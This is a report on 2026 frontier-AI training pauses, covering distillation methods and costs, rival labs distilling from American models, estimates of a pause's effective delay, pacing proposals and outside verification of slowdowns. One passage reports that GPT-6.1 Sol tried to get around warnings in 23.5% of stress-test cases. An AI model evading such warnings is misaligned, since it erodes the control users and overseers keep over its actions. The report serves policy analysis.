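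The last entry matters because a safety project may produce something that speeds up the paused run. For example, if researchers build a better grader to reduce cheating, the lab could use it in the next frontier RL run as soon as the pause ends. That may be reasonable, since a safer run was part of the aim, but anyone reading the record would see that the exempt work also contributed to the next model's capabilities.

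Labs would not have to publish all of this. Details of misuse filters could help attackers, and training data and reward methods are trade secrets. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's, could read the full record and compare it with the cluster's job log. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as the outside assessor Anthropic accepted in October.

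Even a short public summary would improve on past practice. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes had lacked detail about the changes. A summary of that update would have listed the new reward based on users' ratings, so readers could have seen that OpenAI was trying to make the model more popular as well as fix it.

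## Distillation into smaller models

A lab that stops training its strongest model during a pause can still use that model to improve others through distillation. Researchers call the model that guides the training the teacher and the model that learns from it the student.

### Three ways to train a student

The simplest method is to train the student on the teacher's written answers. The lab collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and throws out bad answers, such as code that fails its tests. It then fine-tunes the student to make each token of the remaining answers more likely. This requires only the teacher's text, so anyone who can buy access to the teacher can do it.

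The drawback is that the student is trained only on text the teacher wrote. When it generates its own text, it makes mistakes the teacher wouldn't have made and then has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data, so one error leads to another.

A lab with access to the teacher's probabilities can pass on more information. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A written answer shows only which token the teacher picked, while the probabilities also show how close the alternatives came. The lab runs both models over the same text and adjusts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

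- D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) ÷ Q(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

In words, draw tokens as often as P would produce them, and average how much more likely P makes each one than Q does, on a logarithmic scale. The result is zero when P and Q are identical. The loss for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at all its positions:

- loss = Σ D(teacher's probabilities at position t ‖ student's probabilities at position t)

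Suppose a text asks for the capital of Australia. The teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 10%, and the student gives them 60% and 40%. With natural logarithms, the divergence at that position is 0.23. The reverse KL divergence, which puts the student's probabilities first in the formula, is 0.31.

The order of teacher and student in the divergence affects what the student learns. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that the reverse divergence penalises a student for giving probability to things the teacher wouldn't write, but not for dropping some of the options the teacher would use. If a teacher splits its probability evenly between two good methods and the student always uses one of them, the reverse divergence is only 0.69, while the original divergence is infinite. A small model may not have room for every method, so the reverse divergence lets it learn one well, though it loses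 some variety.

Reverse KL is the usual choice for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores each token:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. Each token earns a reward, log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.
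5. The updated student answers new prompts.

In the example, "Canberra" gets a reward of +0.41 and "Sydney" gets −1.39. The average reward over what the student would write is −0.31. This is the negative of the reverse divergence, so a higher average reward means a smaller divergence. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) credits the method with reducing the build-up of errors and showing more precisely which tokens to correct. By contrast, ordinary RL often gives a whole rollout a single score.

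The teacher's scores aren't always reliable, however. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats them as a reward in RL and argues that researchers need to check them on text the student has written. If the student begins a muddled answer that the teacher would never have begun, the teacher's probabilities may be a poor guide to the best next step.

Computing the exact divergence requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, saving all of them for 10 billion positions would take 4,000 terabytes, while saving 16 per position would take about one terabyte. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares only the 16 tokens that the student rates most likely. According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), the most widely adopted variant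 uses only the token that the student wrote.

### What distillation costs

Suppose a teacher with 500 billion active parameters writes 10 billion tokens, and a student with 50 billion trains on them once:

- teacher: 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰ = 10²² FLOP
- student: 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

The total is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so this distillation would take less than 0.003% as much compute. With 100 times as many tokens, it would take 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.26% of that estimate.

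The three methods differ more in machine time than in arithmetic. As in the earlier RL example, the table assumes that chips run at 10% of their peak speed when a model generates text and 40% when it trains. It also assumes that they run at 40% when a teacher model processes finished text.

| Method, for 10 billion tokens | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the teacher's written answers | 1.3 × 10²² | About 30,000 | About $60,000 |
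| Match the teacher's probabilities on existing text | 1.3 × 10²² | About 9,000 | About $18,000 |
| Let the student write and the teacher score | 1.4 × 10²² | About 12,000 | About $24,000 |

On-policy distillation needs slightly more arithmetic than training on answers written by the large model, but less than half the machine time, because the large model only has to process text, not generate it. Even the most expensive method, with 100 times as many tokens, would cost about $6 million and occupy a cluster of 100,000 chips for 30 hours.

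These figures exclude the student's pretraining. Pretraining a new 50-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 350 times as much as the smaller distillation but still under 1% of the largest run. The figures also exclude failed trials and the compute used to check answers.

### Why a frontier-only pause leaves it running

A pause that covers only frontier training doesn't stop distillation, because distillation leaves the teacher's weights unchanged and the student it trains isn't the lab's strongest model. An outsider probably wouldn't notice the work either, since generating the 10 billion tokens takes less than 2% of one day's computation in the earlier serving example.

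Distillation may not take much staff time either. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, by itself from a loosely worded prompt. Post-training covers more than distillation, but this case shows that an existing model can do much of the work of improving a smaller one.

A pause can still cover some kinds of distillation, depending on its wording. OpenAI's summer pause covered RL on its "latest models intended for deployment", which could include a new small model for customers. On-policy distillation is so close to RL that *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) trains the student with a standard RL update. A lab could reasonably have counted on-policy distillation as RL, but the pause would not have covered fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers.

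The September pause covered tool-using inference, so Astra couldn't have produced examples of tool use for a student model to copy. But a smaller model could have used the tools itself while Astra scored its attempts, because scoring needs only the text. This loophole depends on the student not being one of the "most capable models", which becomes harder to argue as its capabilities approach Astra's.

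### GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a strong smaller model, during the September pause. The release came one day after OpenAI dropped its plans for GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. Most of the work on Sol was presumably finished before the pause, so the release shows only that OpenAI kept releasing smaller models.

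In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, the company describes the model as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol that nearly matches GPT-6 Astra on agentic coding, computer use and professional work. Sol's standard price is $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives OpenAI's results on three tests:

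| Test | Compared with GPT-6 Sol | Compared with GPT-6 Astra | Cost compared with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 6.4 points higher | Equal | About one-fifth |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline set (computer use) | 7 points higher | 2.1 points lower | About one-seventh per task |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific work) | More than double | Lower; Astra scores 68.1% | $5.47 per task against $23.80 |

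Distillation from Astra would produce this pattern of a large gain over the previous small model, ending at or just below the big model's level, but so could more RL on GPT-6 Sol. The low price isn't conclusive evidence of distillation either, because a company can choose its profit margin. OpenAI's announcement has sections on performance, safety and price, but none on training. It is therefore unconfirmed whether OpenAI distilled GPT-6.1 Sol from Astra or any other model.

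System cards, the safety reports that accompany a release, are a better place to look for a training method. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the related model GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section on data and training.

GPT-6.1 Sol also shows that a smaller model isn't automatically safer. In OpenAI's stress test of computer use, its failure rate was 4.3%, well below GPT-6 Sol's 17.4% but above Astra's 2.4%. It tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of cases, compared with 17.4% for Astra. If a pause exempts smaller models because they are less capable, their safety still needs separate evidence.

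### Does distillation advance the frontier?

The main reason to think distillation doesn't make a student better than its teacher is the training loss. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the student gives a high probability to a better answer to which the teacher gives a low probability, training pushes the student back towards the worse one. A student that learns only from one teacher can take less compute to run than the teacher, but the loss doesn't reward it for surpassing the teacher.

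Labs can get around this limit by using more than one teacher. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a set-up in which each teacher specialises in one field and software sends each question to the teacher for that field. A student that nearly matched each teacher in that teacher's field could be better overall than any of them. A lab can also add a reward that doesn't depend on the teacher, such as whether a program passes its tests, so the student can learn solutions the teacher wouldn't have found.

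Some of OpenAI's recent smaller models match or beat larger ones, but none is a clear case of a student beating its own teacher. GPT-6.1 Sol equals GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, came out on 17 November and beats GPT-6 Astra on the LifeVal test at about one-seventh of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). However, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day, and if GPT-6.2 Sol had a teacher at all, it may have been that model. GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a programming test but did not pass it.

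A cheaper student model can also help a lab advance its frontier, even if it is weaker than its teacher. Suppose a large model solves a hard programming task in 30% of attempts, and a student at a fifth of the price solves it in 25%. The lab can buy five attempts by the student for the price of one by the large model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. The lab can then train a larger model on the successful attempts. This works only where software can check whether an answer is correct, but that is also where RL works best.

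The saving is greater for experiments. At the same efficiency, a student with a tenth of the teacher's active parameters can generate ten times as many rollouts on the same chips, so researchers can test ten times as many rewards or sets of tasks before they choose one for the frontier run. Models that need less compute also let a lab run more research agents. OpenAI says many of its employees already use GPT-6.2 Sol as their default model. *Muted Distillation* aims to further reduce the compute that agents use by hiding the student's private reasoning from the teacher during training, so that the student learns to solve tasks with fewer tokens.

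Ordinary distillation into a smaller model therefore advances the frontier mostly indirectly, by making later research cheaper, which is a reasonable basis for exempting it from a short pause. The exemption shouldn't cover everything a lab calls distillation, because combining several specialists in a lab's largest model is frontier training. A pause that limits how capable the student can be after training would cover that case, whatever the method.

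A release hold doesn't prevent distillation either, since a lab can use an unreleased model as a teacher. The student models might then reach customers before the teacher, and could inherit the faults that led the lab to hold the teacher back.

### Distillation by rivals

Rivals that train on the output of a lab's products usually have to use the teacher's written answers, because they can't see its full probabilities. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price, 10 billion output tokens would cost them $500,000. That is far more than OpenAI would spend to generate the tokens in the example above, but it is a small expense for a large AI company.

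Some companies have collected much more than that. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, describes an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models that targeted software engineering and long tasks. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, that is 151 billion tokens, 15 times the amount in the example. In February, Anthropic had disclosed about 16 million exchanges by Chinese companies, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax.

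ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' lead. The first estimate is close to Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American labs often use their best models internally for months first. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months for this, making the current gap about nine months.

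The larger figure builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. By its count, the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even including the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad. IFP calculates from past growth in capabilities with compute that this advantage should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, based partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek with its R1 model. ChinaTalk's author suspects that the full benefit of following the leaders is somewhat greater.

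IFP's figures leave a gap of 6.5 months, which is consistent with the gap Epoch AI observed. But the 13-month lead is calculated for a world without distillation, which nobody can observe, and ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation itself scarce. The result also depends heavily on the compute ratio. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.3 months to the lead if all four count equally. If the true ratio were eight, the expected lead would fall to just under ten months. Since the observed gap is seven months, only about three months could then be attributed to distillation.

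ChinaTalk, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, argues that there is little reason to expect labs with less compute to find better methods faster than labs that can run more experiments. This weakens the objection that Chinese labs may keep up by using their chips more cleverly. Chinese inventions also spread to American labs.

ChinaTalk warns against attributing the whole benefit of following close behind to distillation. It prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader faces less wind. A company a few months behind can copy methods that others have already proven, and can buy RL environments and data for much less than the first buyers paid. It can also learn from published research and gossip, or steal secrets and even a model's weights. It could still do all of this if distillation were blocked.

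American labs are nonetheless trying to block distillation of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning from users and run classifiers that look for attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data collected by distillers by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data.

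Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. It works well for a maths problem whose answer is a single number, because a student model learns very little from the answer alone. But when Claude works as a programming agent, the customer sees the code and the sequence of commands, many of which run on the customer's own machine. A rival can train on those actions, check the code with tests and add its own RL.

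This makes the choice between pausing training and holding back a release more important for a lab considering a pause. During a training pause, rivals can still learn from the lab's best model, but if the lab holds back a new model, they have to keep learning from the old one. ChinaTalk gives the example of a six-month hold. If following American labs is worth about six months to Chinese labs, they would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects that American labs would lose part of their lead, though probably not all of it, under limits on compute or on automated research.

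Anthropic's November measures combine the two approaches. How much the hold slows rivals depends on how much they still have to learn from the company's existing models, which remain available to copy.

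## Estimating how much a pause delays progress

A lab that stops a training run for six weeks doesn't necessarily end up six weeks behind. Much of its progress comes from work that continues, and it can use the idle staff and machines to make up part of the rest. The useful quantity is the effective delay, which is how much later a given capability arrives because of the pause. A rough estimate needs three numbers:

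- effective delay = length of the pause × dependent share × (1 − recovered share)

The dependent share is the part of the lab's progress that relied on the paused work. The recovered share is the part of the lost progress that the lab makes up by redirecting staff and machines.

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and Anthropic's pretraining delay will last at least 42. Suppose half of each lab's progress depended on the paused work and each lab recovers 40% of the lost progress. The effective delay is then 11 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3.3 days for OpenAI and at least 42 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12.6 days for Anthropic.

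Both shares are assumptions, because neither lab has published figures from which an outsider could calculate them. The answer changes a lot when they do:

| Assumed dependent share | Assumed recovered share | 11-day pause | 42-day pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 11 days | 42 days |
| 80% | 20% | 7.0 days | 26.9 days |
| 50% | 40% | 3.3 days | 12.6 days |
| 20% | 70% | 0.7 days | 2.5 days |
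| 0% | Any | 0 days | 0 days |

The wording of an announcement helps determine which row to use. If a pause covers tool-using inference as well as training, researchers also lose their coding agents, which raises the dependent share and lowers the recovered share. If a lab postpones pretraining but continues RL on its existing base model, the dependent share falls and the recovered share rises. The pause's length also needs checking. OpenAI's wider pause may have lasted only six days, in which case the middle row's assumptions give a delay of 1.8 days.

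### Why the same pause can cost everything or nothing

The formula averages over everything a lab is working on. How much a pause delays a single model's release depends on whether other work is waiting for the paused run.

Suppose that RL on a new model needs both a finished pretraining run, due on 1 March, and a set of new RL environments, due on 22 March. The pretraining run has 21 days of slack. An 11-day pause in pretraining delays nothing, and a 42-day pause delays RL by 21 days. But if the environments are ready in February, everyone is waiting for the pretraining run, and each day of the pause delays the model by a day. In general:

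- delay to the model = length of the pause − slack, or zero if the slack is longer

A short pause can therefore cause no delay at all. A second pause in the same project is likely to delay it more than the first, because the first has used up the slack in the schedule.

Neither calculation includes training that the lab discards, as OpenAI did with the run that led to its September pause. Safeguards can also delay progress more than the pause in which a lab introduces them. The monitoring in the earlier RL example added almost five days to a six-week run, compared with the 3.3 days estimated for OpenAI's pause.

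### What a capability chart can show

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a complete standstill would reduce progress by about 0.5 points over 11 days and about 1.7 points over 42 days. Under the middle row's assumptions, the losses are about 0.1 and 0.5 points.

Losses that small are hard to see because a model's score can move by up to a point when Epoch AI re-estimates the index, even though the model hasn't changed. The frontier takes about 24 days to gain a point, and on the middle row's assumptions, a pause would have to last about 81 days to delay progress by that long.

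The chart also moves in jumps, because it gains a point only when someone tests a new model. A lab might lose two weeks of progress and still release its next model on schedule, slightly weaker than it would have been. Nobody outside the lab could tell, because the chart doesn't include the model the lab would have released without the pause.

Faster progress outside the pause can hide even a large delay. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. A lab that worked at twice last year's pace but stopped completely for six weeks would still make 1.77 times last year's progress, so a chart would show an acceleration despite the pause.

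Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to the work that matters most. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on OpenAI's internal use of AI. He looks at the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks had implied. Naam attributes this to real work being messier than test tasks. But both of OpenAI's headline pauses fell in the same months, so the data can't separate the effect of messy work from any effect of the pauses.

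A chart is more useful for long slowdowns. If no lab improved on the best score for six months, the frontier would be about 7.5 points below its trend, well beyond the error from re-estimation. But the chart wouldn't show whether the cause was a deliberate pause, a failed training run or labs not releasing their best models. Other measures, such as the prediction-error figures OpenAI now publishes, may reveal smaller changes.

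### Testing the labs' claims

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He reasoned that only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to twelve months.

Amodei's description fits the release date of the next model if the pretraining schedule has no slack, but it is harder to defend for Anthropic's progress as a whole. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, while an effective delay of 12.6 days is about a seventh. For a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese models, six weeks is 12% to 23% of the lead and the effective delay is 3% to 7%.

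In the notes to his essay, Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research will offset part of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That could mean offsetting 10% of the delay or 90%.

An outside estimate is close to the high end. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, which suggests that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Two to three days out of 42 is 5% to 7%. If half of Anthropic's progress depended on the postponed run, the company would have to recover 86% to 90% of the lost progress to keep the delay that short. Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because Amodei was discussing the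 next model and Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities arrive. A lab may have more time to catch up before dangerous capabilities arrive than before its next model.

A more basic objection is that the safety decision may have delayed the run by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's staff and chips may have been due for other work then anyway. If unfinished data or late chip deliveries would have held up the run for four of those weeks, the decision added only two, and the effective delay falls to 4.2 days. Anthropic expects a large amount of new computing capacity in December, which fits this objection, but there is no direct evidence that the run would have started late without the pause.

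Reasonable evidence suggests that Anthropic moved the date. In its prospectus of 26 October, the company already stated that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Its main complaint is that outsiders can't check the original date or see when pretraining starts. It adds that products kept arriving on schedule, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Those launches are weak evidence against a real delay, since postponing pretraining in November wouldn't affect what customers could buy that month.

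Anthropic's share price isn't a reliable measure of the delay either. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day because the company was joining major indexes.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is vaguer about the company's September pause, saying that it came "at a real competitive cost" but giving no figure. An effective delay of two to three days would be a small disadvantage when leads last for months. The abandoned run, the computing power spent on red-teaming and the loss of live internet access during training could all add to it. OpenAI was also arguing that every lab should follow shared standards, which gave it a reason to emphasise the disadvantage of acting alone. The claim is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how large the disadvantage was.

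Google's releases are better evidence that a lab can lose ground by slowing down. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The releases show that Google was not waiting, but not that it sped up in response to Anthropic's delay, because it must have done most of the work on these models before the delay began.

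A rival's progress also limits how far one lab's pause can delay the frontier of the whole industry:

- delay to the frontier = the lab's effective delay or its lead over the next lab, whichever is shorter

If Anthropic led by 30 days, an effective delay of 12.6 days would hold back the frontier by the full 12.6 days. If it led by five days, the same delay would hold back the frontier by only five, because a rival's model would then set it. If Anthropic wasn't leading, its pause wouldn't delay the frontier at all, although it would still reduce the number of labs working at the frontier.

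### Proposals that would slow progress more

Amodei wants a law that would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A qualified government agency could extend the wait. The rule can delay progress more than a single pause of the same length would, because it applies to each new generation. If a model can't help build its successor for two months, the successor arrives later and then has to wait as well.

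Lifland estimates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule applied throughout the same period, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the comparison suggests that a short wait repeated with every model slows progress more than one six-week delay in pretraining.

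The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four stronger options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by requiring labs to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Labs could prepare by generating training data before the halt, and their staff could keep looking for ways to make inference cheaper during it.

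A less drastic rule would reserve at least 70% of a lab's computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. For comparison, Anthropic used at least 66% of its compute for research, training and internal work in the first half of 2026, though that included safety work. To stop labs from disguising capability research as safety research, the rule would require them to publish the results and most of the code. A lab that cheated would then be funding discoveries that its competitors could use for free. Labs also couldn't train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since either would turn serving customers into a source of training data.

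How much such a cut would delay progress depends on whether it is a one-off reduction or a lasting limit on growth. The LessWrong post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* measures a lab's capability by the effective compute behind its best model, which is the computing it has put into training, adjusted for improvements in software. The rate of progress is:

- rate of progress = computing performance × software efficiency ÷ effective compute so far

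If a lab cuts its computing performance to a tenth, its rate of progress immediately falls to a tenth as well. If computing performance and software efficiency together were growing tenfold a year before the cut and keep growing at that pace from the lower level, the rate of progress recovers to about half its old value after one year and about 92% after two. In the long run, the lab ends up one year behind. The true delay would be longer, because a lab with less computing power would also improve its software more slowly.

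Limiting the growth of compute causes a delay that keeps increasing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that AI can complete, and finds that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. If the length had been doubling every four months, it would double every eight. This result depends on the contestable assumption that better algorithms come from experiments that need ever more compute. If AI researchers could make large advances in software without more chips, a limit on compute would delay progress less.

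The AI Futures Project acknowledges a related weakness in its plan for dividing up compute. Most of the extra time would come while models were still fairly weak, when slowing down is least valuable. It therefore offers an alternative that would have more effect later, under which labs could use a model for research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. That is about 20 times as long as Anthropic's 14 days. The rule would do little to hold labs back if AI turned out to contribute little to research, so people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to oppose it.

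In the long run, the group would prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors inside each lab would estimate the chance that its work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1% a month. This would reward a lab for making its models safer as well as for slowing down. But it would depend on the assessors being competent and resisting pressure from the companies to change their estimates.

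Other proposals start with lighter measures. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that the government define in advance when automated research becomes severely risky. Past that threshold, the government would give labs incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines a hard cap on total research compute, a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, and a separate limit on each training run.

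All of these proposals aim for much more time than the pauses of 2026 provided. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time for alignment. Anthropic's delay was 12.6 days, so gaining one year would take 29 delays of that length.

### Catching up after a pause

A lab may be able to recover lost time once a restriction ends. Suppose a pretraining run normally takes 90 days, and the lab has 50% more chips after a 42-day delay than before it. If training speeds up in proportion, the run takes 60 days and the lab recovers 30 of the 42 days it lost. It also starts the run with better data and more small experiments finished.

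AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies two conditions for rapid progress after a limit on training compute. First, the limit has to end suddenly, or labs have to find a way around it. Second, progress has to be able to return most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. Anthropic's delay could meet both conditions, because the company decides when the delay ends and will have more computing capacity by then. OpenAI's 11-day pause was probably too short for much new capacity to build up.

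Catching up after a pause shortens the delay, and it also gives researchers less time to study each model if stronger models follow weaker ones more quickly. The blogger felipecalerof warns in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that pausing and resuming too early may leave no more time in the critical period than not pausing would, and possibly less. The risk increases with the length of the restriction. The AI Futures Project worries that a long international agreement would leave large amounts of computing power ready for a very fast race if it collapsed.

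The best reply is to design the end of a restriction as carefully as its start. A cap that rises gradually, or a tax that a government can adjust, doesn't release all the spare capacity at once. Safety work done during a pause also remains useful afterwards. If Anthropic uses its six weeks to make its model weights harder to steal, they stay harder to steal even if the next model arrives on its original date. A pause can therefore be worthwhile with almost no effective delay, but the delay is then a poor measure of its value, which comes from the work the lab did.

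### What rivals do in the meantime

The most common objection to a pause by one lab is that its competitors will use the time. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that each week of holding back lets rivals release better models and win over customers, investors and researchers. It points to OpenAI's safety framework, which since 2025 has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic similarly concluded, in a report summarised by Fudan University, that a pause by a single lab would accomplish much less than a coordinated one.

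When OpenAI announced its slowdown in August 2026, the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described Meta as doing the opposite. But by mid-September, Meta had delayed one of its own models. Google continued to release models throughout the autumn. There is no good evidence that any lab paused because another one had.

Amodei's answer is a law that covers every American frontier lab, so that caution doesn't put one company at a disadvantage. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the regulator would become the single point of failure, and that large labs would shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out. The design of the rule can reduce the risk from relying on one regulator. The AI Futures Project notes that a limit on compute applies equally to all frontier companies, whereas a risk assessment depends on judgment and gives a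 hostile government more room to punish a particular firm.

A US law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, but the AI Futures Project argues that those labs depend partly on copying American models and methods. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. The government could also lift the restrictions if Chinese labs came close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back.

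ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a lab that gives up much of its compute loses fewer steps than the size of the cut suggests. Each halving of compute sets a lab back about 3.3 months, according to the Institute for Progress figures discussed earlier. American labs that halved their research compute would therefore lose roughly half of a seven-month lead, or less if Chinese labs also slowed because they had weaker models to copy.

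These replies support a slowdown of months, and the time available runs out if China keeps going. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

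## Checking an announced slowdown from outside

Estimates of an effective delay depend on facts that only the lab has, such as what it stopped, when, and what it would otherwise have done. An international agreement would need better evidence, since each side would be relying on figures from companies it competes with. Outsiders have some ways to check a lab's account. The weakest evidence is an executive's statement, and the strongest comes from assessors who work inside the company.

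### Statements, releases and benchmark scores

An executive's statement is often the only public source for what a pause covers, but it carries more weight when events could show it to be false. In his November announcement, Amodei named a stage of training, a minimum length and two months of the year, so a leaked job log could show that the statement was false. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that their company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Tech Trenches points out that they specified no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body. It is hard to think of an ordinary event that would show OpenAI had broken that commitment.

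Written safety policies are usually more specific, but labs rewrite them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level, a tier of safeguards for riskier models, by the time one of its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude 4 Opus under third-level safeguards in May 2025 without defining the fourth level in the promised detail. Anthropic replied that a later version of the policy had replaced the 2023 text. In February 2026 it also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Its announcement about January is therefore good evidence of its current intentions, but weaker evidence that it will follow through.

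Release dates are easy to check but reveal little about training. METR found that Anthropic had three unreleased models that had finished training in July, in August to September and in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A lab with finished models in reserve can keep releasing them for months after it stops training. A gap in releases doesn't show that training has stopped either, because a lab can hold back a model without pausing training. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If the postponed run follows the schedule in the earlier example, the delay won't affect release dates before mid-May 2027.

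Benchmark trends can reveal a change of pace that lasts many months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results it had not seen. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. One lab's pause of a few weeks is far too short for this method to detect, as the index arithmetic showed.

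Public scores also lag behind a lab's current progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that Anthropic's released models alone could be explained by one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. With the newer models, METR estimated 1.9 times on the same kind of index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

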